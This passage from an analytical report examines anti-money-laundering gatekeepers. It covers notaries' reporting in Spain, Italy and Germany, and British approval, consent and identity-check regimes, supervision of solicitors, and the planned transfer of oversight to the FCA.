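4. Analysts look for a plausible business reason. They consult the property register, company accounts and the internet, and may ask the notary for documents or for an informal impression of the client.
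5. The unit closes the case with written reasons, keeps watching the person or property, or sends a report to Sepblac, Spain's financial intelligence unit.

Notaries can also alert the unit themselves, and a list of risk indicators helps them decide when. Some indicators are factual, such as a party over seventy or a payment from someone outside the deal. Others require judgement, such as a purchase that seems out of proportion to the buyer's business.

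The government created the unit in 2005 because, according to Ministerio de Economía y Hacienda's *Orden EHA/2963/2005* (2005), Spain had slightly more than 2,900 notaries working separately, which the ministry called "atomization". Under the order, the unit reports to Sepblac on behalf of the notary involved and names that notary.

FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2019) treated notaries as the most important non-financial profession in Spain and raised the country's rating for preventive measures from moderate to substantial. The higher rating also reflected progress by banks, money-transfer firms and others, so it can't be credited to the index alone. CNUE (2019), the association of European notaries and therefore an interested party, reported that an FATF guide presented the Spanish system as a model.

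The central search depends on what each notary enters in the index. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in Spain* (2014) praised how quickly authorities could find a company's owner, but raised relatively minor concerns about how far notaries verified the owner and the chain of ownership. If a notary accepts a false name without question, the unit will search for patterns around the wrong person.

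### Reporting a deal and refusing it

The Spanish unit has taken over most of the reporting, but each notary still carries out client due diligence and decides whether to sign. In Gomá Lanzón's account, a notary who spots one risk indicator looks for others. If there are none, the notary need not alert the unit unless the one found is very strong. If the indicators are serious and verified, the law requires the notary to refuse to sign.

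A notary who is unsure about a planned deal can send it to the unit before signing. Otherwise, the unit usually learns of a deal from the index, up to two weeks after the parties have signed, when the flat has already changed hands. The search across deeds can help investigators trace the buyer and perhaps seize the flat, but only the notary could have prevented the sale.

Spain's registrars, who enter property sales and company changes in the public registers, show how separate the duty to report a suspicious transaction is from the duty to hold it back. *The Prevention of Money Laundering* (2025), from the registrars' central unit, CRAB, says that they have no duty to hold back a transaction that looks suspicious. Yet Sepblac's *Main activity data in 2025* records 747 reports from registrars and 573 from notaries. Spain had 1,280 registrars and 2,794 notaries at the end of 2017, so if those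 numbers have stayed about the same, registrars filed almost three times as many reports per head. Some reports from the two groups may concern the same sales.

Italian notaries reported deals worth about €5.1 billion in the second half of 2025. The parties had already completed €4.8 billion of these, or 94%. Italian law generally requires gatekeepers to report before acting, with exceptions that include cases where a notary has a legal duty to receive the deed or where a delay could hamper an investigation.

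The UIF can suspend a transaction, but rarely does. UIF's *Presentazione del Direttore* (2026) records 146 cases in 2025, from all types of reporter, in which the UIF considered a suspension, and 16 in which it ordered one. The suspended transactions were worth €1.5 million. In another 26 cases, worth over €5 million, investigators were interested in the transaction but the judicial authorities preferred to let it proceed. Stopping a transaction can alert a suspect, so a completed one is not always a failure. In Britain, gatekeepers who suspect laundering instead ask for consent before they proceed.

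Nobody publishes a comparable count of the deeds that Italian or Spanish notaries refuse. A notary who asks an awkward question may also lose the client before there is anything to refuse or report. The evidence that notaries notice and report suspicious deals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prevent them.

### Why notaries report more than lawyers

Spain's notaries filed 573 reports with Sepblac in 2025, and lawyers filed 25. According to the FATF's 2019 assessment, only about 400 law firms and individual lawyers had declared that they did work covered by the rules. Measured against those 400, lawyers filed one report for every 16 firms or practitioners, while notaries filed one for every five notaries, a ratio of about three to one. Counting all 154,583 lawyers in the assessment would raise the ratio to about 1,270 to one, but most of them don't do work that the rules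 cover.

Much of the difference in Spain may therefore come from the kind of work each profession handles. The volume of notaries' work widens the difference further. The Spanish index grew by roughly 8 million documents a year up to 2017, or nearly 3,000 per notary. At that rate, notaries file one report for about every 14,000 documents. A lawyer who handles thirty property deals a year and reports one client a decade would report far more often per deal. However, the figure of 400 relies on lawyers' own declarations, and some lawyers who do covered work may not have declared it.

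This explanation doesn't fully account for the gap in Italy. Even if only one Italian lawyer in a hundred did covered work, those lawyers would have filed one report for every 43 of them in 2025, while notaries filed an average of two each.

A second explanation is the notaries' legal monopoly. Clients who dislike being questioned still need a notary, so a notary risks less by asking questions. Notaries' public office may also matter. Germany is a test of both explanations, because its notaries had a monopoly on property deeds and held public office. Yet the German financial intelligence unit received only 17 reports from them in 2019.

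German notaries had to report what they learned while giving legal advice only if they knew that the client was using the advice for laundering. In October 2020, a regulation listed circumstances in property deals that notaries and other legal professionals must report, such as certain links to high-risk countries or a price far from the market value. Notaries filed more than 1,600 reports that year, although the regulation applied for only the last three months.

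The notaries, their monopoly and their office did not change in October 2020, so they cannot explain the increase. The obvious cause is a clear duty to report that overrode professional secrecy. But the German figures don't show that notaries became better at detecting launderers. They may have known about the same odd deals before and not reported them, or they may now report harmless deals because one item on the list applies.

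Central support is a third possibility. It clearly matters in Spain, where the unit searches for suspicious activity and writes the reports. Italian notaries can also report through their National Council, which UIF (2025) noted alongside a 14.1% rise in their reports in the second half of 2024. Under Italian law, the council forwards a report without the notary's name, which may reassure a notary whose client has links to organized crime. But Italian accountants can report through their professional body in the same way, according to AteneoWeb's guide to the UIF's instructions, and they filed only 275 reports. A reporting channel is evidently not enough if members have few suspicions or don't think that forming them is part of their job.

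Gatekeepers may also report to protect themselves from blame. CRAB (2022) states that Spanish registrars who inform the central unit are exempt from liability, which gives them a reason to pass on doubtful cases. This could produce many worthless reports, as in Takáts's crying-wolf model. But the central unit receives cases before Sepblac does and can close weak ones, so defensive reports need not take up the state investigators' time.

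The German reform makes a clear reporting duty the best-supported of these explanations. The Spanish figures show that reporting also depends heavily on the kind of work each profession does. A monopoly probably helps by ensuring that suspicious deals reach a notary. Three countries are too few to separate the causes, particularly because notaries usually have several of these advantages at once.

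### What the number of reports can show

Italian notaries file about two reports each per year, ten times the Spanish rate of about one for every five notaries. The Spanish unit filters out cases before they reach the authorities, and organized crime may give Italian notaries more to report, so the ratio doesn't measure the notaries' relative performance.

The number of reports can also change quickly. According to Fisac CGIL's *Rapporto annuale Segnalazioni Operazioni Sospette 2024*, Italian notaries filed 2,239 more reports in 2024 than in 2023, which works out at a 29% increase. Reports from Spanish registrars doubled in 2024 and then fell by 17%. Laundering through property is unlikely to have doubled and then fallen in the same way. New guidance, a training course or a change in software can alter a profession's reporting within months.

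A successful gatekeeper might file fewer reports. If launderers learn that notaries ask hard questions, they may buy gold or move their money to another country instead. Notaries would then see fewer suspicious deals and file fewer reports, which would look like neglect. A rise in reports is also hard to interpret, because it can reflect more crime, more vigilance or more fear of fines.

Investigators' use of the reports is a better measure. The UIF's director said that the Guardia di Finanza's specialist unit had given positive feedback some 44,400 times on reports analysed in 2024 and 2025. The UIF analysed about 308,000 reports in those years, so at most about one in seven interested that unit. At the Anti-Mafia Investigation Directorate, reports contributed to more than half of the preventive measures, such as seizures of suspected mafia property. Those measures accounted for 70% of the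 assets it seized and 36% of those it confiscated, by value.

These results are impressive, but they cover reports from every source, and most come from banks. A contribution may also be small, because investigators may already have known about the suspect. The UIF rates the risk of each report and publishes the ratings for broad groups. In 2025 it gave a high or medium-high rating to 44% of the reports it analysed from banks and the post office, but to only 27% of those from the non-financial sector. Notaries file less than a third of that sector's reports, and the rest come from others such as casinos, gold dealers and cryptocurrency firms, so notaries' own reports may be better or worse than the sector's average.

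The UIF's director asked those who file reports to choose carefully what they send and to avoid automatic approaches. He warned that uncritical use of automated models, including those based on artificial intelligence, can make people less able to recognize new kinds of laundering, and said that such tools cannot replace professional judgement.

### Pol's estimate for the whole system

Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that anti-money-laundering rules as a whole reduce criminals' finances by less than 0.1%. The authorities recover about $3 billion a year from perhaps $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, while businesses spend around $300 billion on compliance, about a hundred times the amount recovered.

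If Pol's estimate is roughly right, the best-performing notaries belong to a system that lets almost all criminal money through. The estimate is a useful corrective to official reports that treat more filings and inspections as success. It also fits the FATF's own finding that many countries have good laws but poor results.

But every number in the calculation is uncertain. Nobody knows how much criminals earn, and estimates of global compliance costs extrapolate from what some firms say they spend. Pol acknowledged that the data were poor. Levi, Reuter and Halliday had already argued, in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), that the available statistics were too weak to judge how well the system works. That objection also applies to claims that the system has failed.

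Italy shows how much the estimated share of criminal proceeds confiscated depends on the country and the definition. The FATF credits Italy with confiscating more than €7 billion over the evaluation period, which is at least €700 million a year even when spread over the full ten years since the previous evaluation. According to Gómez Muñoz's summary, €19.7 billion of Italy's underground economy came directly from criminal activity in 2022. The confiscations would be about 3.6% of that, dozens of times Pol's global rate. The comparison makes Italy look more successful than it is, because the €19.7 billion leaves out much of what tax evaders gain, and the seized property may include mafia fortunes built up over decades. Much of the credit also belongs to the police and prosecutors.

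Pol's method also counts only money that the state takes back. It leaves out crimes that people abandon because the profits would be too hard to spend, and the extra cost of hiring nominees and forging papers. Defenders of the system say that this deterrence is its main purpose. They may be right, but they have not measured it, and the email experiments suggest that the rules often added no more than a few emails to the work of obtaining an anonymous company.

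A worldwide average is of limited help for notaries because it combines Spain, which has a central index, with countries that barely supervise their gatekeepers. It also doesn't measure whether buyers refused by a notary then bought a flat elsewhere. To find that out, researchers would have to follow refused buyers or compare property purchases before and after a country changed its notaries' duties. Germany's 2020 regulation would be a natural place to start because it changed notaries' reporting duties for property deals in particular, and the date of the change is known.

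## Rules that require approval case by case

Of all the gatekeeper rules, three in Britain most resemble asking a person to approve a single action by an AI agent. Each makes a particular act wait for a particular decision, so they leave a clearer record than the rules for notaries, whose refusals nobody counts. A bank needs a senior manager's approval before it takes on a politician as a customer. A bank or solicitor who suspects that money is criminal can ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent before moving it. Company directors must prove their identity, either to the state or to an authorized firm, before Companies House, the public register of companies, will accept certain filings.

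### Senior managers and politically exposed customers

Under British regulations, a bank needs senior management's approval before it starts doing business with a politically exposed person, a category that includes officials' relatives and known close associates. Unlike Luther Denis, the IT worker who fronted 184 firms, a senior manager can refuse, has a career to lose and can send staff to find out more.

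*Banks’ management of high money-laundering risk situations* (2011), a report by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, shows how this worked in practice. From May 2010, the FSA visited 27 banking groups, interviewed their staff and read files on high-risk customers. It chose banks because their products or customers carried a high risk of money laundering, not because of existing concerns about their controls.

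Many cases went wrong before they reached a senior manager. More than a third of the banks had no effective way to identify politically exposed customers, so staff might not realize that the rule applied. One small bank relied on a business manager who supposedly knew every politically exposed person in the country but could not say how many there were. Elsewhere, relationship managers, who look after wealthy customers, had apparently rated customers as low risk to avoid sending their cases to a senior manager. At one major bank's private wealth arm, almost all the files the FSA read on politically exposed customers were marked low risk, including some that mentioned serious corruption allegations.

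Over half the banks failed to make meaningful extra checks on risky customers, and three quarters failed to establish properly where the money came from. On forms that asked about a customer's wealth, staff left the answer blank or wrote "from business", "not known" or "money left over from shopping trips to the UK". A quarter of the banks stopped asking at the first obstacle, for example when a customer said his English was too poor to explain how he had become rich.

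Senior managers therefore often relied on a summary by someone who wanted the customer. Banks rewarded many relationship managers mainly for profit and new business, much like the loan officers on volume pay. At a fifth of the banks, relationship managers left out or played down allegations in their briefings. Some dismissed allegations because the customer was "very nice", "trustworthy" or "from a respectable family". One major bank had researched a former government minister thoroughly, but the four-page paper for its approval committee left out his link to a military officer. The officer had awarded him valuable business assets and faced serious allegations of corruption himself. A foreign bank's British branch charged relationship managers' departments for outside intelligence reports, and the managers often chose not to order them.

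Better information would not always have changed the decision. One member of an anti-money-laundering team approved some customers despite knowing considerable negative information about them, writing that he was happy to go ahead "provided there is sufficient business to justify the risk". At another bank, the officer responsible for reporting laundering saw no point in collecting information, because the bank would accept customers even if they faced serious criminal allegations. Around a third of the banks appeared willing to accept a very high risk of laundering as long as they saw little immediate danger to their reputation or from the regulator.

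The records often did not show whether a manager had thought about the case. At more than a third of the banks, committee minutes and other records of approval were vague, and sometimes the FSA could not tell whether anyone had considered serious allegations.

Over half the banks did have a clear policy for referring risky cases to more senior staff, and a few automatically referred the riskiest politicians' cases to very senior managers, including the chief executive. The percentages count banks, not decisions, so a bank with a serious weakness may still have handled many customers properly. The FSA did not report how many customers senior managers turned down, the most direct evidence of whether their approval mattered. But it had found many of the same weaknesses in 2001, when it examined how British banks had handled accounts linked to Nigeria's former military ruler, Sani Abacha.

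This time the FSA imposed fines. Coutts, a private bank, paid £8.75 million, according to RPC's *FSA delivers on AML promise* (2012). Its anti-money-laundering team had to approve high-risk customers, yet ACAMS Today's *Lessons Learned from Coutts’ £8.75 Million Fine for AML Control Failings* reports that the FSA found failures in the checks on 62% of 61 customer files. Requiring a second approval evidently did not make the private bankers complete their work. Penalties for individuals were rarer, but the FSA fined Habib £525,000 and its former money-laundering reporting officer £17,500, according to Comsure's *Analysis and case study Habib Bank AG Zurich*.

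The regulator punished banks for weak systems without having to prove that a particular customer had laundered money. In 2013, for example, it fined Guaranty Trust Bank's British arm £525,000 for failing to follow or document its own procedures, including those for senior management approval (HSF Kramer, *FCA fines bank for anti money laundering failings*, 2013). Fines for missing paperwork, like this one, encourage banks to improve their records more than their decisions.

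The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, still includes the 2011 findings in its handbook. In July 2024 it published a review that Parliament had ordered after British politicians complained that banks questioned them excessively or closed their accounts. The FCA concluded that most firms did not subject politicians to disproportionate checks, though it wanted improvements. Because the review was mainly about whether banks asked too much, it is weak evidence on whether senior managers have become better at refusing.

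### How the consent regime works

Suppose a solicitor is selling a house for a client and begins to suspect that he bought it with the proceeds of fraud. If she completes the sale and sends him the money, she may commit a laundering offence herself. She can ask the NCA's financial intelligence unit for a "defence against money laundering", which lawyers often still call consent. If she gets it, completing the sale as described in her request will not make her guilty of the main laundering offences.

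The National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) sets out the procedure.

1. The solicitor describes the property, the reasons for her suspicion and exactly what she intends to do. She must not complete the sale while she waits.
2. The NCA has seven working days, starting on the first working day after she files. It can grant the request, refuse it or ask for more information. It can also close a request that is incomplete. She then has no defence, and the clock starts again if she files a new request.
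3. If the seven days pass without any response, she has a defence, just as if the NCA had granted one.
4. If the NCA refuses, a moratorium of 31 calendar days begins, during which investigators can try to freeze the property. A court can extend it. If the moratorium ends and the NCA has still not granted the request, she has a defence anyway.

A refusal therefore only delays the transaction unless investigators act.

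The NCA considers only specific requests. It rejects "I want to act for the client" as too vague, but will consider a request to complete a particular sale, repay a named lender £167,000 and send £334,500 to a specified account. It also won't consider either/or requests. For example, it might let a suspect put money into a house, where investigators can still find it, but not let him have the money back if the purchase fell through. If a solicitor asked for permission to do either, a single yes would also allow the refund that the NCA wanted to prevent.

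The guidance states that a defence is not "approval", "permission" or "clearance", and does not mean that the money is clean. The solicitor must still decide for herself whether to continue. Some professionals have asked for a defence because they could not complete their checks on a client, and the NCA warns that its answer does not replace those checks.

### Requests, refusals and silence

The NCA received 57,666 requests in the year to March 2025, or about 230 per working day. According to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance*, these led the authorities to deny suspected criminals a record £382.6 million, 59% more than the year before. "Deny" includes freezing money, so some of it may return to its owners. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that more than £103 million came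 from a single request. Without that request, the increase would have been about 16%.

Banks, building societies and payment firms made about 70% of the requests. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* list 1,291 from solicitors and only nine from trust or company service providers. Firms choose their own category, and some that form companies may register as accountants or lawyers. Still, nine requests in a year is very few for a trade whose clients include people trying to hide money.

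The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024) breaks down the previous year's 57,081 requests. The NCA refused 2,881 (5%) and expressly granted 10,419 (18%). For the other 77%, either the NCA's silence gave the requester a defence or the NCA closed the request, and the report does not separate the two. Unless the NCA closed more than three quarters of these, more defences came from silence than from express grants.

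If the NCA does not reply to a request, an officer may still have read it, seen nothing worth pursuing and let the time limit pass. The NCA says that it triages every request, and its decisions took an average of 3.11 days, well within the limit. But the solicitor cannot tell whether an officer considered the request or nobody read it properly. Nobody has put their name to the decision either, so it lacks the recorded approval that a sign-off requires.

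Investigators froze or took assets immediately in 1,797 of the cases the NCA refused, or 62%. In 1,804 of the refused cases, the NCA knew of no earlier police investigation, so the request had probably brought the money to its attention. This is better evidence of prevention than anything available for notaries, because a professional noticed something, the transaction stopped and the authorities secured the money.

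Refusals rose by 44% in 2023–24, while requests fell by 23%. Part of the fall probably came from a rule change in January 2023. Banks and payment firms could already operate a customer's account without asking first if the amount was below £250, and the government raised that threshold to £1,000. With fewer small cases to read, officers may have had more time for the rest. The NCA credits better targeting and better requests. But a new levy also paid for nearly 400 more investigators, analysts and other specialists across the country, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the lighter caseload helped. The threshold has been £3,000 since July 2025.

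### The Law Commission's criticism

In 2017 the Home Office asked the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, to review the consent regime. The commission's *Money Laundering* explains that it had to look for reforms within the existing legislative framework. Its 2019 report found that too many requests and reports were poor. According to White & Case's *SAR reform* (2019), some businesses were reporting defensively, agencies were struggling to review the material in time, and people who were reported could suffer significant and unnecessary financial loss.

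The commission also found that 15% of the reports in its sample did not meet the legal test of suspicion. Mayer Brown's *UK Money Laundering and the Future of SARs* (2019) attributes poor defensive reports partly to confusion about the rules and partly to fear of prosecution for failing to report. The consent regime adds to the incentive to over-report in Takáts's model, because a request can protect the person who files it even if nobody at the NCA replies.

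The commission nevertheless recommended keeping the regime and making it more efficient, and the people it consulted overwhelmingly supported keeping it. A critic at RUSI, a defence and security think tank, wrote in *Kicking the Can Down the Road* that noise was drowning out the useful information and that the proposals were disappointingly timid. He accepted that the government had given the commission very narrow terms of reference.

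### What a default of "yes" does

The default matters mainly when reviewers don't have time to decide every request. In a hypothetical example, 200 requests arrive each day, ten of which should be refused, and staff can review only 120. If they choose at random, the 80 they don't review will include about four bad requests and 76 harmless ones. Approving those 80 by default lets the four bad requests through, while refusing them blocks the 76 harmless ones.

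Rejecting unread requests by default is better here only if letting one bad transaction through does more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. The case for approving them by default gets stronger if the staff are good at picking out suspicious requests to read. If only one of the 80 unread requests were bad, letting it through would have to do more than 79 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

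Defaults also affect who notices a shortage of staff. If requests double to 400 and the staff can still examine only 120, 280 go unread each day, including about 14 bad ones. Under a default of "yes", nobody outside the agency is likely to complain, since launderers and honest customers all get their money. Under a default of "no", about 266 honest customers a day have a reason to complain. The agency might then get more staff, but its officers might also start granting requests without reading them, which would in effect restore the default of "yes" while making the records look better.

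There is a good case for Britain's choice. Suspicion is a low threshold, and a bank may have to hold up a family's house purchase or a company's wages without being able to explain why. A deadline makes the state bear some of the consequences of its own delay. A mistaken approval can also sometimes be reversed. Of the £240.1 million denied to suspected criminals in 2023–24, £49.7 million came from requests that the NCA had granted. A solicitor's report can help investigators find the money later, even though it did not stop the sale. This argument is much weaker when the money goes to a country that will not help recover it, or when the act cannot be undone.

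A short deadline can also lead reviewers to refuse requests they have not finished investigating. The NCA later granted 906 of the requests it had refused in 2023–24, compared with 72 the year before. This was mainly because investigators increasingly used the 31-day moratorium that follows a refusal to look further into cases they could not settle in seven working days. This is sensible for investigators, but it means the number of refusals overstates how often they concluded that a transaction should not happen.

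### Identity checks at Companies House

For years, Companies House had little power to question what people filed, and its register included directors named Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and the people who control new companies have had to prove who they are. Existing directors must do so before their company files its next annual confirmation statement, or Companies House will reject the filing (Companies House, 2025).

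People who must verify their identity for Companies House can do so directly through a government website or pay an authorized corporate service provider, such as an accountant, solicitor or company formation firm. *Being an authorised corporate service provider*, by Companies House, says that these firms must already have a British anti-money-laundering supervisor. The provider must give Companies House a statement that it has verified the person's identity to the required standard. It does not have to state what the company is for or where the company's money comes from.

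ACCA's *Companies House identity verification* (2025) reduces the check to one question: "Is this person who they say they are?" ICAEW's *ACSP and ID verification* contrasts this fixed procedure with client due diligence, which should vary with the risk. Anyone who provides both services must still do both sets of checks, but they could easily end up doing only the identity check, because Companies House will reject filings without it.

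Luther Denis would have passed the identity check because he used his real identity. The hidden owner should also verify his identity if he controls a company, but Companies House cannot ask him to do so unless somebody tells it about him. Limited partnerships like the ones Denis fronted were not yet in the scheme in June 2026, and the government had given no date for including them.

The check should work better against invented people and stolen identities, which are a large problem. Between March 2024 and May 2026, Companies House removed 145,000 registered office addresses and 73,000 incorporation documents that it suspected people had used without consent, according to *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), an article by the British campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. By March 2026, Companies House had issued 3.81 million personal codes to people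 who had verified their identity.

Many others missed their deadlines. From November 2025 to May 2026, Companies House sent 983,000 letters about failures to comply, when the register held 5.5 million companies. In May, 183,000 people who controlled companies were in default. Most were probably disorganized rather than dishonest, and existing directors had a year-long transition period. Companies House had referred some cases to the Insolvency Service, which can shut down sham companies, leading to 19 investigations. Stronger penalties were due from November 2026, but Spotlight on Corruption put the maximum fine at only £2,000, which would do little to deter someone using a company to move millions.

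None of these figures shows how carefully authorized providers check identities. Company Record's *Britain's ACSP Gatekeepers, One Year On*, a commercial blog, says Companies House rejected about 4% to 6% of firms' applications to become providers, mostly because of incomplete details or expired registrations, and had suspended fewer than twenty providers. These second-hand figures, even if accurate, mainly measure whether firms completed their own paperwork. A client who fails one provider's check can try another, as the invented consultants did when they shopped for a company. Companies House planned to require all agents who file for clients to register, but no earlier than November 2026, according to its *Authorised Corporate Service Providers*.

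### The three rules compared

| | Senior manager's approval | NCA consent regime | Companies House identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Usually a small share of a bank's customers | 57,666 requests in 2024–25 | 3.81 million people verified by March 2026, by either route |
| Time allowed | No fixed limit | Seven working days, then 31 days or more after a refusal | No fixed limit for the provider, but the client has a filing deadline |
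| Information | A file and summary from staff who may profit from a yes | The professional's account, plus what law enforcement already knows | Evidence of identity |
| If nobody decides | The bank may not take the customer | The professional gets a defence and may proceed | A new company cannot register, but an existing one stays on the register |
| After a wrong approval | The regulator may fine the bank and occasionally an individual | The professional keeps the defence, though investigators may still freeze the money | The provider may lose its authorization or face prosecution for a false statement |

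Senior managers had few cases to approve and still were not careful, so approval fatigue is unlikely to explain most of the failures of 2011. A chief executive who reviews only one politician's account a month can still make a poor decision if the briefing leaves out the corruption allegations. The NCA handles hundreds of requests a day, but it can compare each one with police information and does not lose a customer when it refuses.

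A default of "no" did not protect the banks in 2011 either. They could not lawfully take on a politician without approval, but relationship managers could give him a low risk rating or persuade a manager to approve him. Companies House has a similar difficulty with existing companies. It can reject a filing from a director who has not proved his identity, but a fraudster who has finished using the company does not need to file anything.

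## Law firms and corporate service providers under inspection

Companies House can see that an authorized provider has vouched for someone's identity, but somebody has to read the provider's files to find out how carefully it checked. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) reads thousands of client files from law firms each year. Its latest figures suggest that firms are getting better at keeping the required documents but not at questioning what is in them.

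### What inspectors find in solicitors' files

The SRA supervised 5,569 firms under the anti-money-laundering rules in April 2025. When it assesses a firm, it reads the firm's written policies and its firm-wide risk assessment, which sets out how launderers might use the firm. It then reads a sample of client files. Each file should contain a risk assessment for that client and that piece of work, proof of identity and, where necessary, evidence of where the money came from.

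The table compares results in the SRA's *Anti-Money Laundering Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) with the following year's, which Rose (2026) reports in *AML compliance improving but solicitors still fined £2.6m*.

| Year to April | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms rated non-compliant | 32% | 22% |
| Firm-wide risk assessments that met the standard | 47% | 60% |
| Written policies that met the standard | 38% | 54% |
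| Files with a missing or inadequate client risk assessment | 16% | 9% |
| Files without evidence of the client's identity | 6% | 5% |
| Files without any check on the source of funds | 10% | 9% |
| Files where nobody had scrutinized the documents on the source of funds | 18% | 18% |

Firms' written assessments and policies improved a lot in a year, but their checks on clients barely changed. The last row, which comes closest to measuring judgement, did not change.

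The SRA inspects riskier firms more often, so these samples are not random, and a different mix of firms could explain part of the improvement. Full compliance is also less common than the first row might suggest. In the year to April 2025, the SRA rated 112 of 833 firms (13%) compliant and 451 partly compliant. The following year, it carried out 966 assessments, referred 206 firms for investigation, put 52 on a compliance plan and told 473 to correct particular faults. If each assessment covered a different firm, about a quarter of the firms faced none of these measures.

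### How a completed form can hide a missing judgement

Suppose a solicitor acts for someone buying a £400,000 house without a mortgage. She copies his passport, marks the work "low risk" and files a statement of his savings. Every document is in place, but the statement proves only that he has the money, and nobody has asked how he got it. The SRA found files in which firms had copied a savings statement without much idea of how the money had built up.

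Many of the risk assessment forms the SRA read asked solicitors only to mark a case high, medium or low, and solicitors often gave no reasons for the rating. The SRA judged 39% of client risk assessments ineffective in 2024–25, including some that covered the firm's operational risks but ignored money laundering. One firm's policy treated money from abroad as high risk, but a solicitor there rated a case involving foreign money as low risk without explaining why.

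SRA reviewers thought the risk rating was too low in only 5% of files. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that solicitors are exercising judgement. Most clients are honest, so a solicitor who marked every case "low" without reading anything would usually agree with a careful reviewer.

Templates cause a similar problem in firm-wide assessments. The SRA told 151 firms that their assessment did not suit their size or type of work, often because they had left a template's specimen text largely unchanged. Some firms wrote the assessment only after the SRA asked to see it, although they had confirmed in January 2020 that they had one.

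In 2024–25, the SRA referred 135 firms for investigation because client risk assessments were missing from their files, and 111 of them had a procedure that staff weren't following. The SRA partly blamed systems that let money arrive or a deal move forward when a check was incomplete. Some firms prevent this with an automatic stop, but a solicitor who can't continue until she enters a risk rating may enter "low" without assessing the risk.

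Firms' internal reviews often missed the same problems. Of the firms the SRA visited in 2024–25, 77% reviewed their own files, but a third of those reviews did not cover the source of funds. About half had commissioned an independent audit, and nearly a third of those audits included no client files. Firms that reviewed their files regularly had more compliant files, but careful firms may be more likely both to review their files and to keep them compliant.

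Inspectors can look for evidence that is hard to get from a form. When the SRA compared what clients had said about their money with the payments in firms' ledgers, the two did not match in 8% of files. An unexpected change in who pays for a house may have an innocent explanation, but the solicitor should have asked for it. The SRA sent 24 suspicious transaction reports to the National Crime Agency in 2025–26, on matters worth more than £102 million in total. Inspectors can therefore find suspicious deals as well as missing paperwork, although usually after the money has moved.

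### What the fines add up to

Law firms and solicitors paid £2.59 million in fines for anti-money-laundering breaches in 2025–26, up from about £1.5 million the year before. Most of that came from 145 settlements averaging about £14,000 each. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which handles the most serious cases, struck off one solicitor and suspended another.

The fines average about £465 a year for each firm the SRA supervised, roughly the price of a few hours of a solicitor's time. The average fine alone is a weak incentive, but an investigation also takes up partners' time, and the SRA publishes its decisions, so clients and competitors can read them. Each firm also has about a one in six chance of being assessed in a given year.

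For most traditional law firms, the SRA has to ask the tribunal to impose any fine above £25,000. It has now sought permission to use a power to impose unlimited fines in economic crime cases, according to *SRA moves to take unlimited fining power for economic crime* (Rose, 2026). Larger fines would help most if the SRA imposed them for unexamined documents as well as missing ones, because a firm can respond to fines for missing checks by collecting papers without thinking about them, as the earlier calculation showed. In 2024–25, failure to assess a client's risk was the most common reason for reports of suspected breaches.

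### Who checks the supervisors

The SRA is one of 22 professional bodies that supervise British lawyers and accountants for money laundering. The Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS), a small public office inside the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), oversees these bodies. Together, the 22 bodies supervise more than 41,400 firms and practitioners with 213 full-time staff and £15 million a year, or about £360 each.

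OPBAS (2026) rated six of the bodies, which it did not name, in eight areas on a scale from "ineffective" to "effective". Three were only "partially effective" at supervision, and three were only partially effective at enforcement. None earned the top rating in either. OPBAS gave four "effective" ratings out of a possible 48, and three of them were for record keeping. The supervisors, like the firms they supervise, seem to find it easier to keep good records than to act on them, although the only "ineffective" rating was also for record keeping.

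OPBAS complained that some bodies were "overly member-centric" and put helping members comply ahead of holding them to account. In the more extreme cases, a body that found a firm without a risk assessment could give it a template to fill in and treat the breach as resolved. The firm then has the document but may not understand its risks any better. Some bodies also let members choose which client files to send for review, so a firm could leave out its worst ones.

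One legal supervisor built an AI model to predict which firms were most at risk of money laundering. The model rated every new firm "medium" because gathering enough data for a more accurate rating could take up to two years. The supervisor was therefore unlikely to inspect new firms early, when it knew least about them. OPBAS suggested checking a sample of new firms to see whether their ratings were right.

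Professional bodies have a conflict of interest similar to the gatekeepers', because their funding comes from the people they inspect. All six bodies had separated supervision from representing members, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it. In 2025, OPBAS issued its first public censure of a professional body, against the Institute of Certified Bookkeepers.

The professional bodies carried out 4,220 desk reviews and visits in 2023–24, covering about 10% of the firms and practitioners they supervise. OPBAS thought this compared favourably with other anti-money-laundering supervisors. The professional bodies' main weakness seems to be what happens after an inspection.

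### The move to the Financial Conduct Authority

In October 2025, the government announced that the FCA would take over this work. The following month, it consulted on how the FCA should supervise lawyers, accountants and corporate service providers, some of whom the tax authority now supervises (UK government, 2025). The professional bodies would keep their other powers over their members.

HM Treasury's *Anti-Money Laundering/Counter Terrorist-Financing (AML/CTF) Supervision Reform* (2026) sets out the new powers. The FCA will keep a public register, and firms will have to be on it to do regulated work lawfully. Lawyers and accountants will face the "fit and proper" test of integrity, competence and past compliance that already applies to corporate service providers. The FCA will be able to give firms directions and appoint an expert to examine them. OPBAS is expected to close once the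 transfer is complete.

Parliament has not yet passed the necessary law. The bill had completed its Lords stages and was in committee in the Commons on 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The government expects the FCA to supervise its first firms before the end of 2028 and all of them by mid-2030, according to Rose (2026), in *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028*. The existing supervisors must therefore keep inspecting for up to four years while preparing to hand over to the FCA, and may struggle to keep experienced staff.

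Many professionals oppose the move. Members of the Lords warned that firms would pay for two regulators and that small firms would suffer most. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, said the FCA seemed to want the professional bodies to keep providing guidance and education unpaid. The Treasury minister, Lord Pitt-Watson, did not expect costs to be materially higher, but said he knew of no specific calculation of the cost of having two supervisors.

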